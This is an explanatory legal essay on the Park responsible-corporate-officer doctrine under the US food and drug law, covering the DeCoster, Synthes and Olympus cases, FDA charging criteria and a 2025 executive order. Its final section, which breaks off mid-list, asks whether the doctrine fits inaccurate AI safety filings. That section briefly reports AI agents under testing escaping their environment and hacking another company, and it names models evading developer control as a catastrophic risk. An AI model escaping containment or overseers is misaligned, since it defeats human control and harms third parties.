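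Yabe's wrongdoing was a failure to report, but prosecutors charged him with shipping misbranded products. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Hisao Yabe* (2018) shows that they used section 331(a), which they later also used against Indivior's executives. Under another section of the Act, a device is misbranded if its maker has not filed a required report about it. Olympus therefore broke the law by continuing to ship the devices after the supplement was due.

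Prosecutors charged the sale of misbranded devices rather than the failure to file a form, perhaps partly because of the fine. A court can set a fine at twice the gain from an offence, and the gain from selling hundreds of misbranded devices is easier to calculate than the gain from not filing a form.

The conviction did not depend on the Park doctrine. Yabe agreed that he knew of the duty to supplement reports and was involved in the failure to supplement them. He had also received the expert's findings himself. An ordinary law against knowingly withholding safety information could have covered the same conduct.

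Neither case resembles the heart-pump example. Baxter and Thaxter were convicted over figures that an employee had deliberately distorted, and Yabe over a report he knew the company might have to make. In both cases the company had shipped the product. Prosecutors may have brought other cases against officers over an honest mistake in a report, or over an inaccuracy with no product shipped, since minor pleas attract little notice. But the best-known prosecutions over bad information all relied on a shipment, even though section 331(q)(2) does not require one.

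## Prison for officers not shown to have known

Shaun Thaxter received a six-month prison sentence although prosecutors had not shown that he knew about the false data. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Park* whether the Constitution allows this, since Park's penalty was only a $250 fine. At the 1975 hearing, the government conceded that prison would raise "more serious due process problems", urged the justices not to decide them, and said that trial judges were reluctant to jail such officers. Keisler, Dornan and colleagues (2017) cited this concession in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, where they asked the Supreme Court to review the prison sentences of two egg company executives, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter.

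### Salmonella in Iowa

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, which kept five million laying hens in 73 barns in Iowa, and Peter DeCoster was its chief operating officer. In August 2010 officials traced an outbreak of salmonella, a bacterium that causes fever and diarrhoea and can kill, to the company's eggs. The recall covered about 550 million eggs. Federal health officials linked 1,939 reported illnesses to the outbreak. They estimated that it might have sickened more than 56,000 people, because they assume that 29 cases go unreported for every laboratory-confirmed case.

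Judge Mark Bennett's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Defendants' Motions Prior to Sentencing* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa, 2015) describes what FDA inspectors saw that month. Mice and frogs were in the laying areas, and the manure in one building reached the rafters. Manure in one room had pushed the screen out of the door, which let rodents in. About one egg in 516 carried salmonella, compared with an expected national rate of one in 20,000.

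In June 2014 the company pleaded guilty to bribing a federal inspector, selling eggs with false dates, and selling adulterated eggs. Jack and Peter each pleaded guilty to a single misdemeanor as responsible corporate officers. They admitted that they had enough authority to detect and stop the sale of contaminated eggs if they had known of the contamination. The government agreed that it had found nobody at the company who knew, before the FDA investigated, that the eggs were contaminated.

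Bennett sentenced each man to three months in prison, a year of supervised release and a $100,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Quality Egg, Company Owner And Top Executive Sentenced*. He then encouraged them to appeal and said he would do so in their place.

### What the judge found

Bennett accepted that neither man knew the eggs were infected, but he found that both knew of the danger. Salmonella tests in the barns had been coming back positive since 2006, and increasingly often, and the DeCosters were generally aware of the results. Yet apart from one check in 2009, the company did not test its eggs or keep any off the market until July 2010, when a new federal rule took effect. The family had got rid of salmonella at its farms in Maine, but Bennett found that it had not followed the same methods in Iowa. He concluded that the two men "knew, or should have known" that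 the eggs needed more testing. That phrase covers both knowledge and carelessness, so it leaves open which he thought applied to the DeCosters.

The defence had some good answers. The company had hired the consultants who helped in Maine, vaccinated its hens and cleaned barns that tested positive. No law required it to test eggs before July 2010, and the tests it ran once the rule took effect were all negative until the outbreak. The two sides' experts disagreed about the cause of the outbreak, and Bennett declined to rely on either. But a producer with four years of bad results from its barns had an obvious reason to test the eggs, even when the law did not require it. The finding of carelessness seems sound, and much of it rested on facts the DeCosters had agreed to or not disputed.

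Bennett's reasoning was weaker when he turned to the dishonesty of the company's employees. They had bribed an inspector to release substandard eggs, once with $300 from petty cash, and had falsified safety records for auditors. They had also put new dates on old eggs, but the prosecutors had no evidence that either DeCoster knew about that. One witness was ready to testify that he told Peter about the first bribe afterwards, and that Peter told him never to do it again. But the evidence about the bribes conflicted, so the prosecutors did not ask Bennett to find that either man had known of them at any particular time.

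Bennett nevertheless inferred that the DeCosters had created a workplace where employees felt comfortable bribing officials, and perhaps felt pressure to. The appeals court later said he had determined that the two men knew of the bribes, which is more than the prosecutors had asked him to find.

Bennett also had to explain why he was not following the 2007 decision to spare the Purdue Frederick officers prison. He pointed out that their plea agreements had ruled out prison and that Jack DeCoster, unlike them, had a criminal record. Bennett himself had sentenced DeCoster in 2003 for employing people who had no right to work in the United States.

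### The argument against prison

The DeCosters did not dispute their guilt. They argued that prison of any length for this offence would violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take away a person's liberty without due process of law. Their argument had three premises:

1. The offence is vicarious. Other people ship the contaminated eggs, and the officer is guilty because of his place in the company.
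2. Due process allows only light penalties for vicarious guilt.
3. Prison is not a light penalty, however short the sentence.

The second premise had considerable support. In 1959 Pennsylvania's highest court struck down a three-month sentence for a man whose employees had sold alcohol to minors, but let his $500 fine stand. In the 1980s the highest courts of Georgia and Minnesota rejected vicarious criminal liability for similar sales. The idea goes back at least to 1866, when English judges upheld the conviction of a quarry owner whose workmen had thrown rubbish into a river against his orders, explaining that the case was criminal in form but civil in substance.

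The DeCosters' best precedent was *Lady J. Lingerie v. City of Jacksonville* (1999), from the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and neighbouring states. A city ordinance made the owners of adult entertainment businesses criminally liable for their employees' violations. The judges compared this to the liability in *Park*. They held that the city could fine the owners but could not jail them without proof of more personal blame than a "responsible relation".

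Bennett was not persuaded by the state cases. He noted that the Pennsylvania and Minnesota courts had relied on their own states' constitutions, and that the Georgia court had rejected even fines. He added that Cardozo, whom the DeCosters quoted at length, had left the question of prison open.

### The Eighth Circuit's three opinions

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Iowa and neighbouring states, upheld the sentences by two votes to one in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Each judge wrote a separate opinion.

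Judge Diana Murphy rejected the first premise. She wrote that a supervisor is vicariously liable because of the relationship with the person who did wrong, whereas an officer under *Park* is liable for his own failure to prevent or remedy the violation. Jack had decided which barns to test, and Peter had coordinated much of the work against salmonella and rodents. She concluded that they were "liable for negligently failing to prevent the salmonella outbreak".

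Murphy also rejected the third premise. In a 1975 case about carrying a weapon on to an aeroplane, the Eighth Circuit had held that a maximum of one year in prison was a "relatively small" penalty. In 1943, another appeals court had upheld a three-month sentence under the same Act for a company president who shipped adulterated eggs. Murphy likewise rejected the DeCosters' separate claim that their sentences were cruel and unusual, because three months was well within the limit Congress had set and the outbreak had harmed thousands of people.

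Murphy's distinction between an officer's own failure and vicarious guilt is the one Brickey drew, and it is a fair reading of *Park*. But it does not fully answer *Lady J.*, because the Jacksonville ordinance also punished owners for violations they had the power to prevent, and the Eleventh Circuit still would not allow prison. An officer's own failure can be nobody's fault, as when the careful surgeon left a sponge behind because the packet was mismarked. Murphy therefore also needed the finding of negligence.

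She also addressed the principle that conviction for a crime that requires no guilty mind should not gravely damage the offender's reputation. She answered that a misdemeanor did not brand the DeCosters as felons, and that the record did not identify any civil sanctions they might face beyond their sentences. That answer would be weaker for a drug company executive, because the same conviction can lead to years of exclusion from the federal health programmes.

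Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the DeCosters that jailing someone for vicarious guilt would raise serious constitutional concerns. He avoided the problem by reading the offence as requiring negligence. Where a statute has two plausible meanings, courts prefer the one that raises no constitutional doubt, and Gruender thought *Park*'s language about duty and care supported the negligence reading. He also noted that Justice Stewart's dissent in *Park* described the majority's standard as negligence, and the majority did not contradict him. On this view, a careful officer is not guilty and so cannot be imprisoned for the offence.

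Treating negligence as part of the crime is an attractive solution, but it is hard to reconcile with the conviction the Court upheld in *Park*. It also fits the DeCosters' case badly. They had admitted that they had authority and failed to prevent the violation, but not that they were negligent. If negligence is part of the crime, the government should have had to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt or get them to admit it. Instead, a judge found it after they had pleaded guilty. Gruender answered that they had not challenged the factual basis of their pleas.

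Judge Arlen Beam dissented and would have struck down the sentences. He wrote that no precedent supported prison without "some measure of a guilty mind", and that the government had conceded that nobody at the company knew the eggs were contaminated. He relied on *Staples* (the machinegun case) and on later decisions in which the Supreme Court presumed that a crime requires knowledge. He doubted that the two men had even been negligent, because salmonella is a constant risk on egg farms and the company recalled its eggs as soon as the FDA raised the alarm.

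Beam's rule is probably too broad. In *Staples* the Court interpreted a statute that did not mention knowledge. It did not decide how far Congress may go in dispensing with a knowledge requirement. The Court also counted "short jail sentences" among the light penalties for early public welfare offences. And as Gruender pointed out, the law allows prison for negligence.

His doubt about whether the DeCosters were negligent is harder to dismiss. Keisler and colleagues developed it in their petition, arguing that criminal negligence normally means a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do, and that nobody had established what a reasonable egg producer would have done in 2010. Bennett had found only the ordinary carelessness for which a person might be sued.

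This makes the decision narrower than the result suggests. The FDA Law Blog's *The Biggest Park Doctrine Ruling in Over 40 Years* pointed out that Beam did not dispute the other two judges' view that vicarious liability could not justify prison. Both judges who upheld the sentences relied on the DeCosters' negligence. The case is therefore good authority for imprisoning an officer who did not know of the violation but was careless, and poor authority if the officer was careful.

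### The Supreme Court declines

The full Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case in September 2016, although three judges wanted to. In January 2017 the DeCosters asked the Supreme Court to rule that due process forbids prison for this offence, or else to overrule *Dotterweich* and *Park*. The second request was unlikely to succeed because they had not challenged the doctrine itself in the lower courts. Associations of defence lawyers and manufacturers filed a brief supporting them. NACDL's *DeCoster v. United States* summarises the brief as arguing that officers find it "almost impossible" to defend themselves against such charges.

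In April the government filed a brief opposing review. In 1975 it had treated prison as a difficult question the Court should avoid. But its prosecutors in this case had told Bennett that a year in prison was a relatively small penalty and that people had long gone to prison for strict liability offences.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the DeCosters' case on 22 May 2017, without giving reasons. Such a refusal does not mean that the justices agree with the decision below. The Court's refusal left in place rulings from the Eighth and Eleventh Circuits that are difficult to reconcile. *Egg Executives Get Prison Time* (Henderson, 2017) reported that by late June the father, then 83, and the son, 53, were on their way to prison.

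Two later appeals decisions, *Marschall* in 2023 and the ruling against Timothy Baxter in 2025, lean towards the government but don't resolve the conflict. Neither court had to decide whether an officer can go to prison because of his position alone, since Marschall had sold the goods himself and Baxter was fighting an exclusion rather than a prison sentence.

### The bone cement trials

Four executives of Synthes, a medical device maker, had gone to prison under the doctrine before the DeCosters. In June 2009 the Justice Department announced charges against them, Synthes and its subsidiary Norian over unlawful clinical trials (*International Medical Device Maker and Four Executives Charged*, 2009). Between 2002 and 2004 the companies had arranged for surgeons to test a bone cement on patients without the FDA's authorisation. WHYY's *Execs head to jail for flouting corporate responsibility*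 reported that three patients died soon after surgeons used the cement in their spines.

The four Synthes executives pleaded guilty only to the misdemeanor. In late 2011 two of them received nine months in prison, one eight months and one five months, and each was fined $100,000, according to Jones Day's *Synthes Executives Sentenced to Prison Terms for Strict Liability Misdemeanor Violation*. All four terms were longer than the DeCosters' three months.

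Thomas Higgins, who had been president of the spine division, was one of the two who received nine months. He said he had not known his conduct was illegal, and argued that he could not go to prison for a strict liability offence. Judge Legrome Davis replied that the plea did not limit the facts he could consider at sentencing. He found that Higgins knew the cement was potentially dangerous, and knew or should have known that it needed more testing before anyone used it on people. He also found that Higgins had personally taken part in the decisions to go ahead with the trials, and described a pattern of deceiving the FDA. He rated the wrongfulness of the conduct "11 on a scale of 10" at the hearing for another executive, Michael Huggins.

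If those findings were right, Higgins went to prison for things he had done, and the objection to punishing a man for his place in the company is weak. But none of those things were part of the offence he admitted. Prosecutors in the case of a third executive, Richard Bohner, acknowledged that the crime was "essentially a strict liability offense", then asked for the full year in prison, arguing that the executives had "acted knowingly and intentionally". Keisler and colleagues objected that the Act already has a felony for violations committed with intent to defraud or mislead. They argued that if the government believes an officer acted that way, it should charge the felony and prove it.

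### Proving knowledge after the plea

A jury must find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but a sentencing judge usually needs only to find a fact more likely than not. Suppose the head of the eye-drop company pleads guilty to the misdemeanor and admits only that she had authority over the Ohio plant. At her sentencing, the prosecutor produces an ambiguous email suggesting that she knew about the skipped tests. A jury might well have acquitted her of a felony on that evidence, but a judge who thinks it more likely than not that she knew can send her to prison for up to a year.

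Going to trial would not solve her problem, because the jury would not have to decide whether she knew. Knowledge is not part of the offence, so the jury could convict her on her authority alone, and the judge could then consider the same email at sentencing. Ellison (2011) warned in *Sentencing Hearings for Synthes Executives* that the government's approach might change the risks for anyone charged only with the misdemeanor.

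There is a reasonable case for letting judges consider facts beyond those admitted in the plea at sentencing. They do so for other crimes, and otherwise a careful officer would get the same sentence as a reckless one. Evidence about an officer's conduct can also help her, since proof of great care is a good reason for a small fine. In any case, the Act caps the prison sentence at a year.

But the Supreme Court held in *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000) and *Alleyne v. United States* (2013) that a jury must generally find any fact that raises the maximum or minimum sentence for a crime. The DeCosters argued that if the Constitution allows prison only for an officer with some personal knowledge or involvement, a jury must decide whether he had it. Bennett called this "a silly argument". He reasoned that if prison was unconstitutional he could not impose it, and if it was constitutional the maximum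 was one year whatever he found.

His reply works if, as he believed, the Constitution allows prison even for an officer without fault. It is much weaker under the reasoning of the judges who upheld his sentences. If prison is constitutional only when the officer was negligent, then a finding of negligence raises the maximum lawful penalty from a fine or probation to a year in prison, and *Apprendi* would seem to require a jury to make that finding. The appeals court did not have to decide this because the DeCosters had agreed in their pleas that Bennett could find the facts on the lower standard of proof, and Gruender noted that they had dropped the objection on appeal. Another officer could refuse to sign such a clause, though the prosecutor might then refuse the deal.

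## How prosecutors choose whom to charge

The Act makes far more officers guilty than the government has ever charged. Dormer (2017) pointed out in *50 Ways to Leave Your Lover* that by October 2017 the Act's list of prohibited acts had grown to 56 subsections, many of which a company can break in several ways. A dirty storeroom is a violation, as is a leaflet with one false statement, and in most companies somebody senior had the power to prevent either. Frankfurter relied on "the good sense of prosecutors" in *Dotterweich*, so an officer's risk of prosecution depends mostly on how officials use their discretion.

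### What the FDA looks for

The FDA investigates violations and recommends prosecutions, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring them. In 2010, after a government report criticised the FDA's record on criminal enforcement, the FDA commissioner wrote to Senator Charles Grassley that the agency would use the Park doctrine to hold officers accountable, according to Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim's *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (2022). The FDA also told Grassley that it had criteria for choosing cases. It released them eleven months later, according to Walsh's *FDA Finally Releases "Non-binding" Park Doctrine Criteria*. Walsh thought they were meant to increase the number of prosecutions.

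The criteria appear in the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021). Staff begin with the officer's position, relationship to the violation, and authority to prevent or correct it, which are roughly what a prosecutor must prove under *Park*. Knowledge and participation are not required, but staff may take them into account. The FDA then lists seven other factors:

1. **Harm.** The violation harmed the public or could have. Mice among the flour would count even if nobody fell ill.
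2. **Obviousness.** Mouse droppings on a warehouse floor are obvious. Dotterweich's digitalis tablets, which looked normal at half strength, were not.
3. **A pattern of illegal behaviour, or a failure to heed warnings.** Park's case had both, since the FDA had written to him about one infested warehouse before it inspected another.
4. **How widespread the violation was.** A claim that sales staff repeat to doctors for five years is worse than one bad leaflet.
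5. **Seriousness.** The FDA does not define this, and it overlaps with harm.
6. **The quality of the legal and factual support.** A weak case may fail however badly the officer behaved.
7. **Whether the case is a prudent use of the agency's resources.**

Whether prosecutors charge an officer can depend on factors that have little to do with what the officer did. Of two equally careless executives, only one may be charged because an inspector kept better notes on that executive, or because the agency was busy when the other's case came up.

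These criteria do not protect an officer in court. The FDA describes the list as incomplete, allows referrals when some factors are absent, and states that the criteria create no rights and do not bind it. It also repeats Frankfurter's view that trying to define who is responsible would be futile. It says prosecutors need not prove "intent or even negligence", although Judge Gruender had interpreted the offence as requiring negligence five years earlier.

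Prior warnings used to matter more. In 2008 the FDA wanted to be able to show a judge and jury "a continuous course of violative conduct" and a past failure to correct it. By 2021 a pattern of violations or an ignored warning was only one factor among several. The FDA still gives many people notice and a chance to respond before it recommends charges. It may skip this step if it believes they would destroy evidence or flee, and it usually skips it when recommending only further investigation.

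### How many officers they charge

Neither the FDA nor the Justice Department seems to publish a running count of Park prosecutions, so the available figures come from lawyers and academics who counted different things. The FDA Law Blog's *Will We See More Strict Liability Prosecutions?* (2009) reports that prosecutors used the doctrine extensively in the 1960s and 1970s. Cases then became rare, and Hogan Lovells' *Re-emergence of FDA Park Doctrine Prosecutions* refers to "years of dormancy" before the FDA revised its manual.

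The best recent count, by Daval and colleagues, covers only drugs and medical devices. They searched court databases, legal literature and Justice Department announcements, and found that prosecutors had charged 13 executives from six companies since 2000. Eleven pleaded guilty and juries convicted the other two. Ten of the 13 came from Purdue Frederick, Synthes, Indivior and KV Pharmaceutical. Two more ran Acclarent, which had marketed a sinus device for use with a steroid although the FDA had approved it only for use with salt water. The remaining case involved a pharmacy.

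That is well under one executive a year. The study left out food, so it does not include the DeCosters, and it could not detect cases in which prosecutors threatened a Park charge and settled for something else. But the government acted against companies far more often. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 105 settlements between the government and drug makers from 1991 to 2015, with $11.1 billion in penalties. Of the 16 largest settlements since 2000 that involved violations of the Act, only Purdue's led to a Park conviction.

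Nobody seems to have counted how many of the officers charged had been warned. Daval and colleagues found that prosecutors alleged complicity or personal involvement in all but three of the 13 cases, those of the three Purdue Frederick officers. Gurney and colleagues counted older cases that rested purely on the executive's position, and in most of them the executive had been warned. The two findings shouldn't be combined, because involvement and warnings are different things, but both suggest that prosecutors have seldom charged an officer who was neither involved nor warned.

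Subject to Inquiry, whose law firm employs former prosecutors, similarly reports that prosecutors usually had at least some evidence of felony intent and offered the misdemeanor as a compromise when that evidence had weaknesses. Daval and colleagues objected that this practice largely confines the doctrine to cases where the government could probably have proved intent, and neglects the careless supervision it was meant to reach.

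The FDA Law Blog's *No Walk in the Park* (2022) disagreed with Daval and colleagues' call for more prosecutions. It pointed out that anyone who personally violates the Act, officer or not, can be convicted of the strict liability misdemeanor. An executive who directs illegal marketing herself can therefore be guilty without the doctrine, which makes the true number of Park cases even smaller. Daval and colleagues accepted that several of their cases might not be true Park cases for this reason. On the strictest count, prosecutors relied on the doctrine alone against three drug or device executives in more than twenty years, all from one company.

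The Justice Department has published little about how it selects these cases. The law firm Venable advised executives to study the department's briefs in the DeCoster appeal, because the department had not explained its position so formally since *Park*. Bentivoglio and colleagues wrote in 2018 that prosecutors had mostly been cautious, but they wanted formal safeguards in case that changed.

### The order of May 2025

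Federal policy shifted towards fewer prosecutions on 9 May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14294, "Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations". The order instructs federal agencies but cannot repeal a crime that Congress created. Under the order, prosecutions for regulatory offences should focus on people who allegedly knew that their conduct was unlawful (Federal Register, 2025). Strict liability offences are "generally disfavored", a phrase from a 1978 Supreme Court opinion, and agencies should consider civil or administrative enforcement instead. Each agency had a year to publish a list of its criminal regulatory offences and the mental state each requires. The order "strongly discouraged" enforcement of any offence missing from the list.

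Trump had issued a similar order in the last days of his first term, and Biden revoked it in May 2021, according to Sidley's *Strict Liability in the Crosshairs* (2025).

HHS, the FDA's parent department, announced its own policy in June 2025. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it copied four factors from the order for deciding whether to refer a case to prosecutors:

- the harm or risk of harm;
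- what the accused stood to gain;
- whether the accused had specialised knowledge or a licence in the industry;
- any evidence that the accused was generally aware of acting unlawfully, and knew or did not know the regulation.

The Justice Department later adopted the same four factors for its own decisions. Nearly all drug company executives have specialised knowledge of the industry, which favours a referral. But an executive who did not know that a plant was skipping tests could hardly have been aware of acting unlawfully, and that would now count in her favour. Reed Smith warned that the policy does not bind HHS, so she could not use it to stop a referral.

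The Justice Department was also breaking up its Consumer Protection Branch, whose staff of about 215 had coordinated criminal and civil enforcement of the Act. Ropes & Gray reports that the branch's work went mainly to a new branch of the Civil Division and a new Health & Safety Unit in the Criminal Division. Many experienced lawyers and investigators left the department and the FDA during 2025. Ropes & Gray expects local federal prosecutors, who may know the Act less well, to take on more of the work. Cases may therefore become less consistent as well as fewer.

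On 8 May 2026, HHS (2026) completed its list of offences, with 26 entries from across the department, 14 of them from the FDA. Seven of the FDA's entries were strict liability offences, and the other seven required intent to defraud or mislead, or an earlier conviction. Those categories match the misdemeanor and felony tiers in section 333, so the FDA may have listed the same seven rules twice. Three entries from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had no defined mental state. In its public summary, HHS acknowledged that such differences make it harder for people to understand their responsibilities.

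HHS said it would consider alternatives to strict liability "where appropriate". It can rewrite its regulations and refer fewer cases for prosecution, but only Congress can make the Act's misdemeanor require proof of a defendant's mental state.

### Does the order cover the Act?

It is unclear whether the order applies to the Park doctrine. The Federal Register text defines a criminal regulatory offence as "a Federal regulation that is enforceable by a criminal penalty". Read literally, the order would not cover a case like Park's, because the ban on holding food in insanitary conditions comes from a statute, section 331, rather than a regulation.

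But FDA regulations supply much of the detail. Faegre Drinker's *Is This the Death Knell of Strict Liability Crimes?* (2025) explains that breaking one of these regulations often makes a product adulterated or misbranded. Shipping the product is then a crime under the Act. If the eye-drop company skipped a sterility test in Ohio that an FDA regulation requires, a prosecutor would charge the chief executive under the statute, even though the underlying failure was a breach of the regulation. Reed Smith made much the same point about health-care cases in general.

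The order can be read broadly. One sentence disfavours "strict liability offenses", and the next recommends civil enforcement of "strict liability regulatory offenses". Sidley and Subject to Inquiry both treated the Act's misdemeanor as one of the order's likely targets.

The government's lists suggest a narrower reading. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026) identifies only 62 offenses and explains that the department typically enforces crimes enacted by Congress. Similarly, 14 entries are far too few to cover every FDA regulation whose violation can make a product adulterated or misbranded.

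If the chief executive's lawyer finds that the regulation on sterility tests is missing from the HHS list, she can argue that the order strongly discourages prosecution. The prosecutor can reply that the charge is under section 331, which did not need to be listed. The prosecutor has the better argument on the text, but the lawyer may still persuade the officials who decide whether to charge. She is less likely to win in court, because the order creates no rights that a defendant can enforce. Faegre Drinker suggested that a defendant might instead challenge a regulation that had not gone through the White House review the order requires, but it was unsure how judges would respond.

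### Cases since the order

There seems to be no public report of a responsible-officer misdemeanor charge since May 2025. In most of the prosecutions of individuals that Ropes & Gray reviewed for 2025, the government alleged intent. In June, for example, a jury convicted a former sales executive of conspiring to distribute adulterated and misbranded animal drugs with intent to defraud and mislead. In December, a sleep clinic owner pleaded guilty to selling recalled breathing machines, also with intent to defraud or mislead.

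The absence of new Park cases since the order is weak evidence that prosecutors have changed their practice. Park prosecutions over drugs and devices involved only six companies in the roughly 22 years after 2000, so a gap of a year and a half would not have been unusual before the order. The case of Abbott, an infant formula maker, is better evidence because prosecutors considered charges and then dropped them.

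Four babies who had drunk Abbott's formula fell ill with cronobacter, a dangerous bacterium, in 2021 and 2022, and two died. Investigators found cronobacter at the company's Michigan plant. The bacteria there did not match the samples from the babies, but the FDA said this did not rule out the plant as the source (Beach, 2026, *DOJ ends investigation into infant formula company linked to deadly cronobacter outbreak*).

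Marler (2026), in *Mr. Abbott, You Are Not Going to Jail After All*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that prosecutors had considered a misdemeanor under the Act, a separate charge of misleading the government, and charges against at least one individual. Some prosecutors thought they had enough evidence, but senior officials closed the criminal case. A spokeswoman said the department "does not believe in regulation by prosecution".

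In September 2026 Abbott agreed to pay almost $385 million to settle civil allegations that it had caused false claims to be submitted to government programmes, according to the Department of Justice's *Abbott Agrees to Pay Over $384M to Settle Allegations* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff has opened an inquiry into why the department closed its investigation of Abbott, according to CBS News' *Schiff launches inquiry into DOJ's closure of probe into Abbott Labs*. Abbott had given $500,000 to Trump's inauguration committee, but the press reports do not establish that the gift affected the decision to close the investigation.

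The department may be cutting back prosecutions further than the order requires. CBS News' *Probe of Alibaba unearthed evidence it knowingly let dangerous drugs be sold* reported that the department had not prosecuted Alibaba and was pulling back from criminal cases against companies over food, drugs and devices. The order disfavours prosecuting people who did not know they were breaking the law, so it does not explain leniency where investigators have evidence that a company knew.

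The government still brings civil cases. In September 2026 a federal court ordered a warehouse operator to stop distributing food, drugs and other products until it fixed its operations, according to the FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Gold Star Distribution, Inc* (2026). The court issued the order because of persistent insanitary conditions, much like those at Acme's warehouses. Such orders protect customers directly, and the government obtained them long before 2025. But they give nobody a criminal record, so they may do less than a prosecution to make the heads of other warehouse companies check for rodents before an inspection.

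### What lawyers make of the change

Defence lawyers at Sidley told companies under investigation to consider asking the Justice Department to abandon or modify charges. Subject to Inquiry was more cautious, warning that if prosecutors could no longer offer the misdemeanor as a compromise, they might charge more felonies, and that individuals would suffer most because companies can more easily negotiate to avoid conviction. That danger depends on prosecutors being as keen as before to bring these cases, and the Abbott decision suggests that they may drop them instead.

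Bill Marler, who represents victims of food poisoning and publishes Food Safety News, wants to keep the threat of prosecution. He argues that fear of criminal charges kept people in the food business "on their toes". In Food Safety News' *We still need the risk of criminal sanctions in food poisoning cases*, he listed companies he thought would probably have escaped prosecution under the new policy, including Blue Bell, Chipotle and the DeCosters' egg business. The last example is only partly convincing, because the egg company also admitted deliberate crimes, but prosecutors might not bring the charges against the DeCosters themselves today.

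Gremillion (2026), in *Food safety and corruption*, similarly predicts that companies will invest less in food safety and that more people will fall ill. This prediction is plausible but hard to test. Daval and colleagues had already concluded from continuing misconduct in the drug and device industries that the threat of a Park prosecution deterred too little, if at all, and they recommended prosecuting more often. If they are right, withdrawing a threat that prosecutors seldom carried out may change less than Marler fears, at least for drug companies.

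The new policy may not protect executives for long. A new president can revoke the order, as Biden revoked the earlier one, and federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges. An officer whose company ships a contaminated product in December 2026 could therefore face a misdemeanor charge as late as 2031.

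## Could the same offence work for inaccurate AI safety submissions?

Three US states have passed laws that let them fine an AI developer for a false statement about safety, but none of these laws punishes the developer's executives. A legislature that wanted to punish them could borrow the Park doctrine, with an inaccurate safety report in place of the contaminated food. Most of the doctrine would transfer fairly easily, but "inaccurate" would be hard to define. Two inspectors will usually agree on whether a warehouse has mice, but much of a safety report consists of estimates and judgements on which honest experts differ.

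### What developers must file

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework, which is a plan for measuring and limiting catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

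With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone.

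SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions to be exempt, so an honest but careless falsehood still breaks the law. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller developer that lies seems to face no fine under SB 53.

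The same rule appears almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), part of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly copied it in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From 2028 Illinois will also require an annual independent audit, and the lead auditor must sign to certify the results. No executive of the developer has to sign anything comparable.

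The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to assess and disclose risks, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | When a false statement breaks the law | Highest fine on the developer |
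|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | If material, unless honest and reasonable | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | If material, unless honest and reasonable | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | If material, unless honest and reasonable | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | If intentional or negligent | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

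California and New York reached the same standard, though California started with a stricter rule and New York with a more lenient one. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 added the exception for honest and reasonable statements and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. California's legislators had therefore considered something close to strict liability for companies before softening it. The original RAISE Act banned only false statements that a developer made "knowingly", according to the National Law Review. The current text omits that word, so New York can now fine a developer that was merely careless. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state also cut its penalties to a tenth of their original size.

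One minor rule in New York and Illinois doesn't mention fault. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the state can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information in the statement, after notice and a hearing. This is the closest these laws come to strict liability for a false submission. The rule covers plain facts that anyone can check, and the fine stops growing once the developer corrects the error.

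### Proposals to use the criminal law

An early draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) required an AI developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual certificate of compliance "under penalty of perjury". The governor later vetoed the bill. Perjury requires knowing that a statement is false, so an executive who signed an inaccurate certificate believing it was true would not have committed perjury. The certificate would mainly have made it harder to claim that nobody senior had read it.

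A more recent proposal would create a new crime for companies rather than executives. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) responds to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the proposal, a developer would be guilty if an AI system it had built and deployed caused serious enough harm, unless the developer proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* to show that American law already allows the act and the fault in a crime to come from different parties. But he would not make liability strict, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express.

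He would accept strict liability in regulatory law for a developer that misses a reporting deadline or releases a model without a required audit. Both are failures to file something, which a court can establish by checking dates. He does not discuss reports that are filed on time but are inaccurate.

### The offence in Park's form

Modelled on *Park*, an offence for inaccurate submissions would have three elements:

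1. A developer published or filed an AI safety submission that was inaccurate in a material respect.
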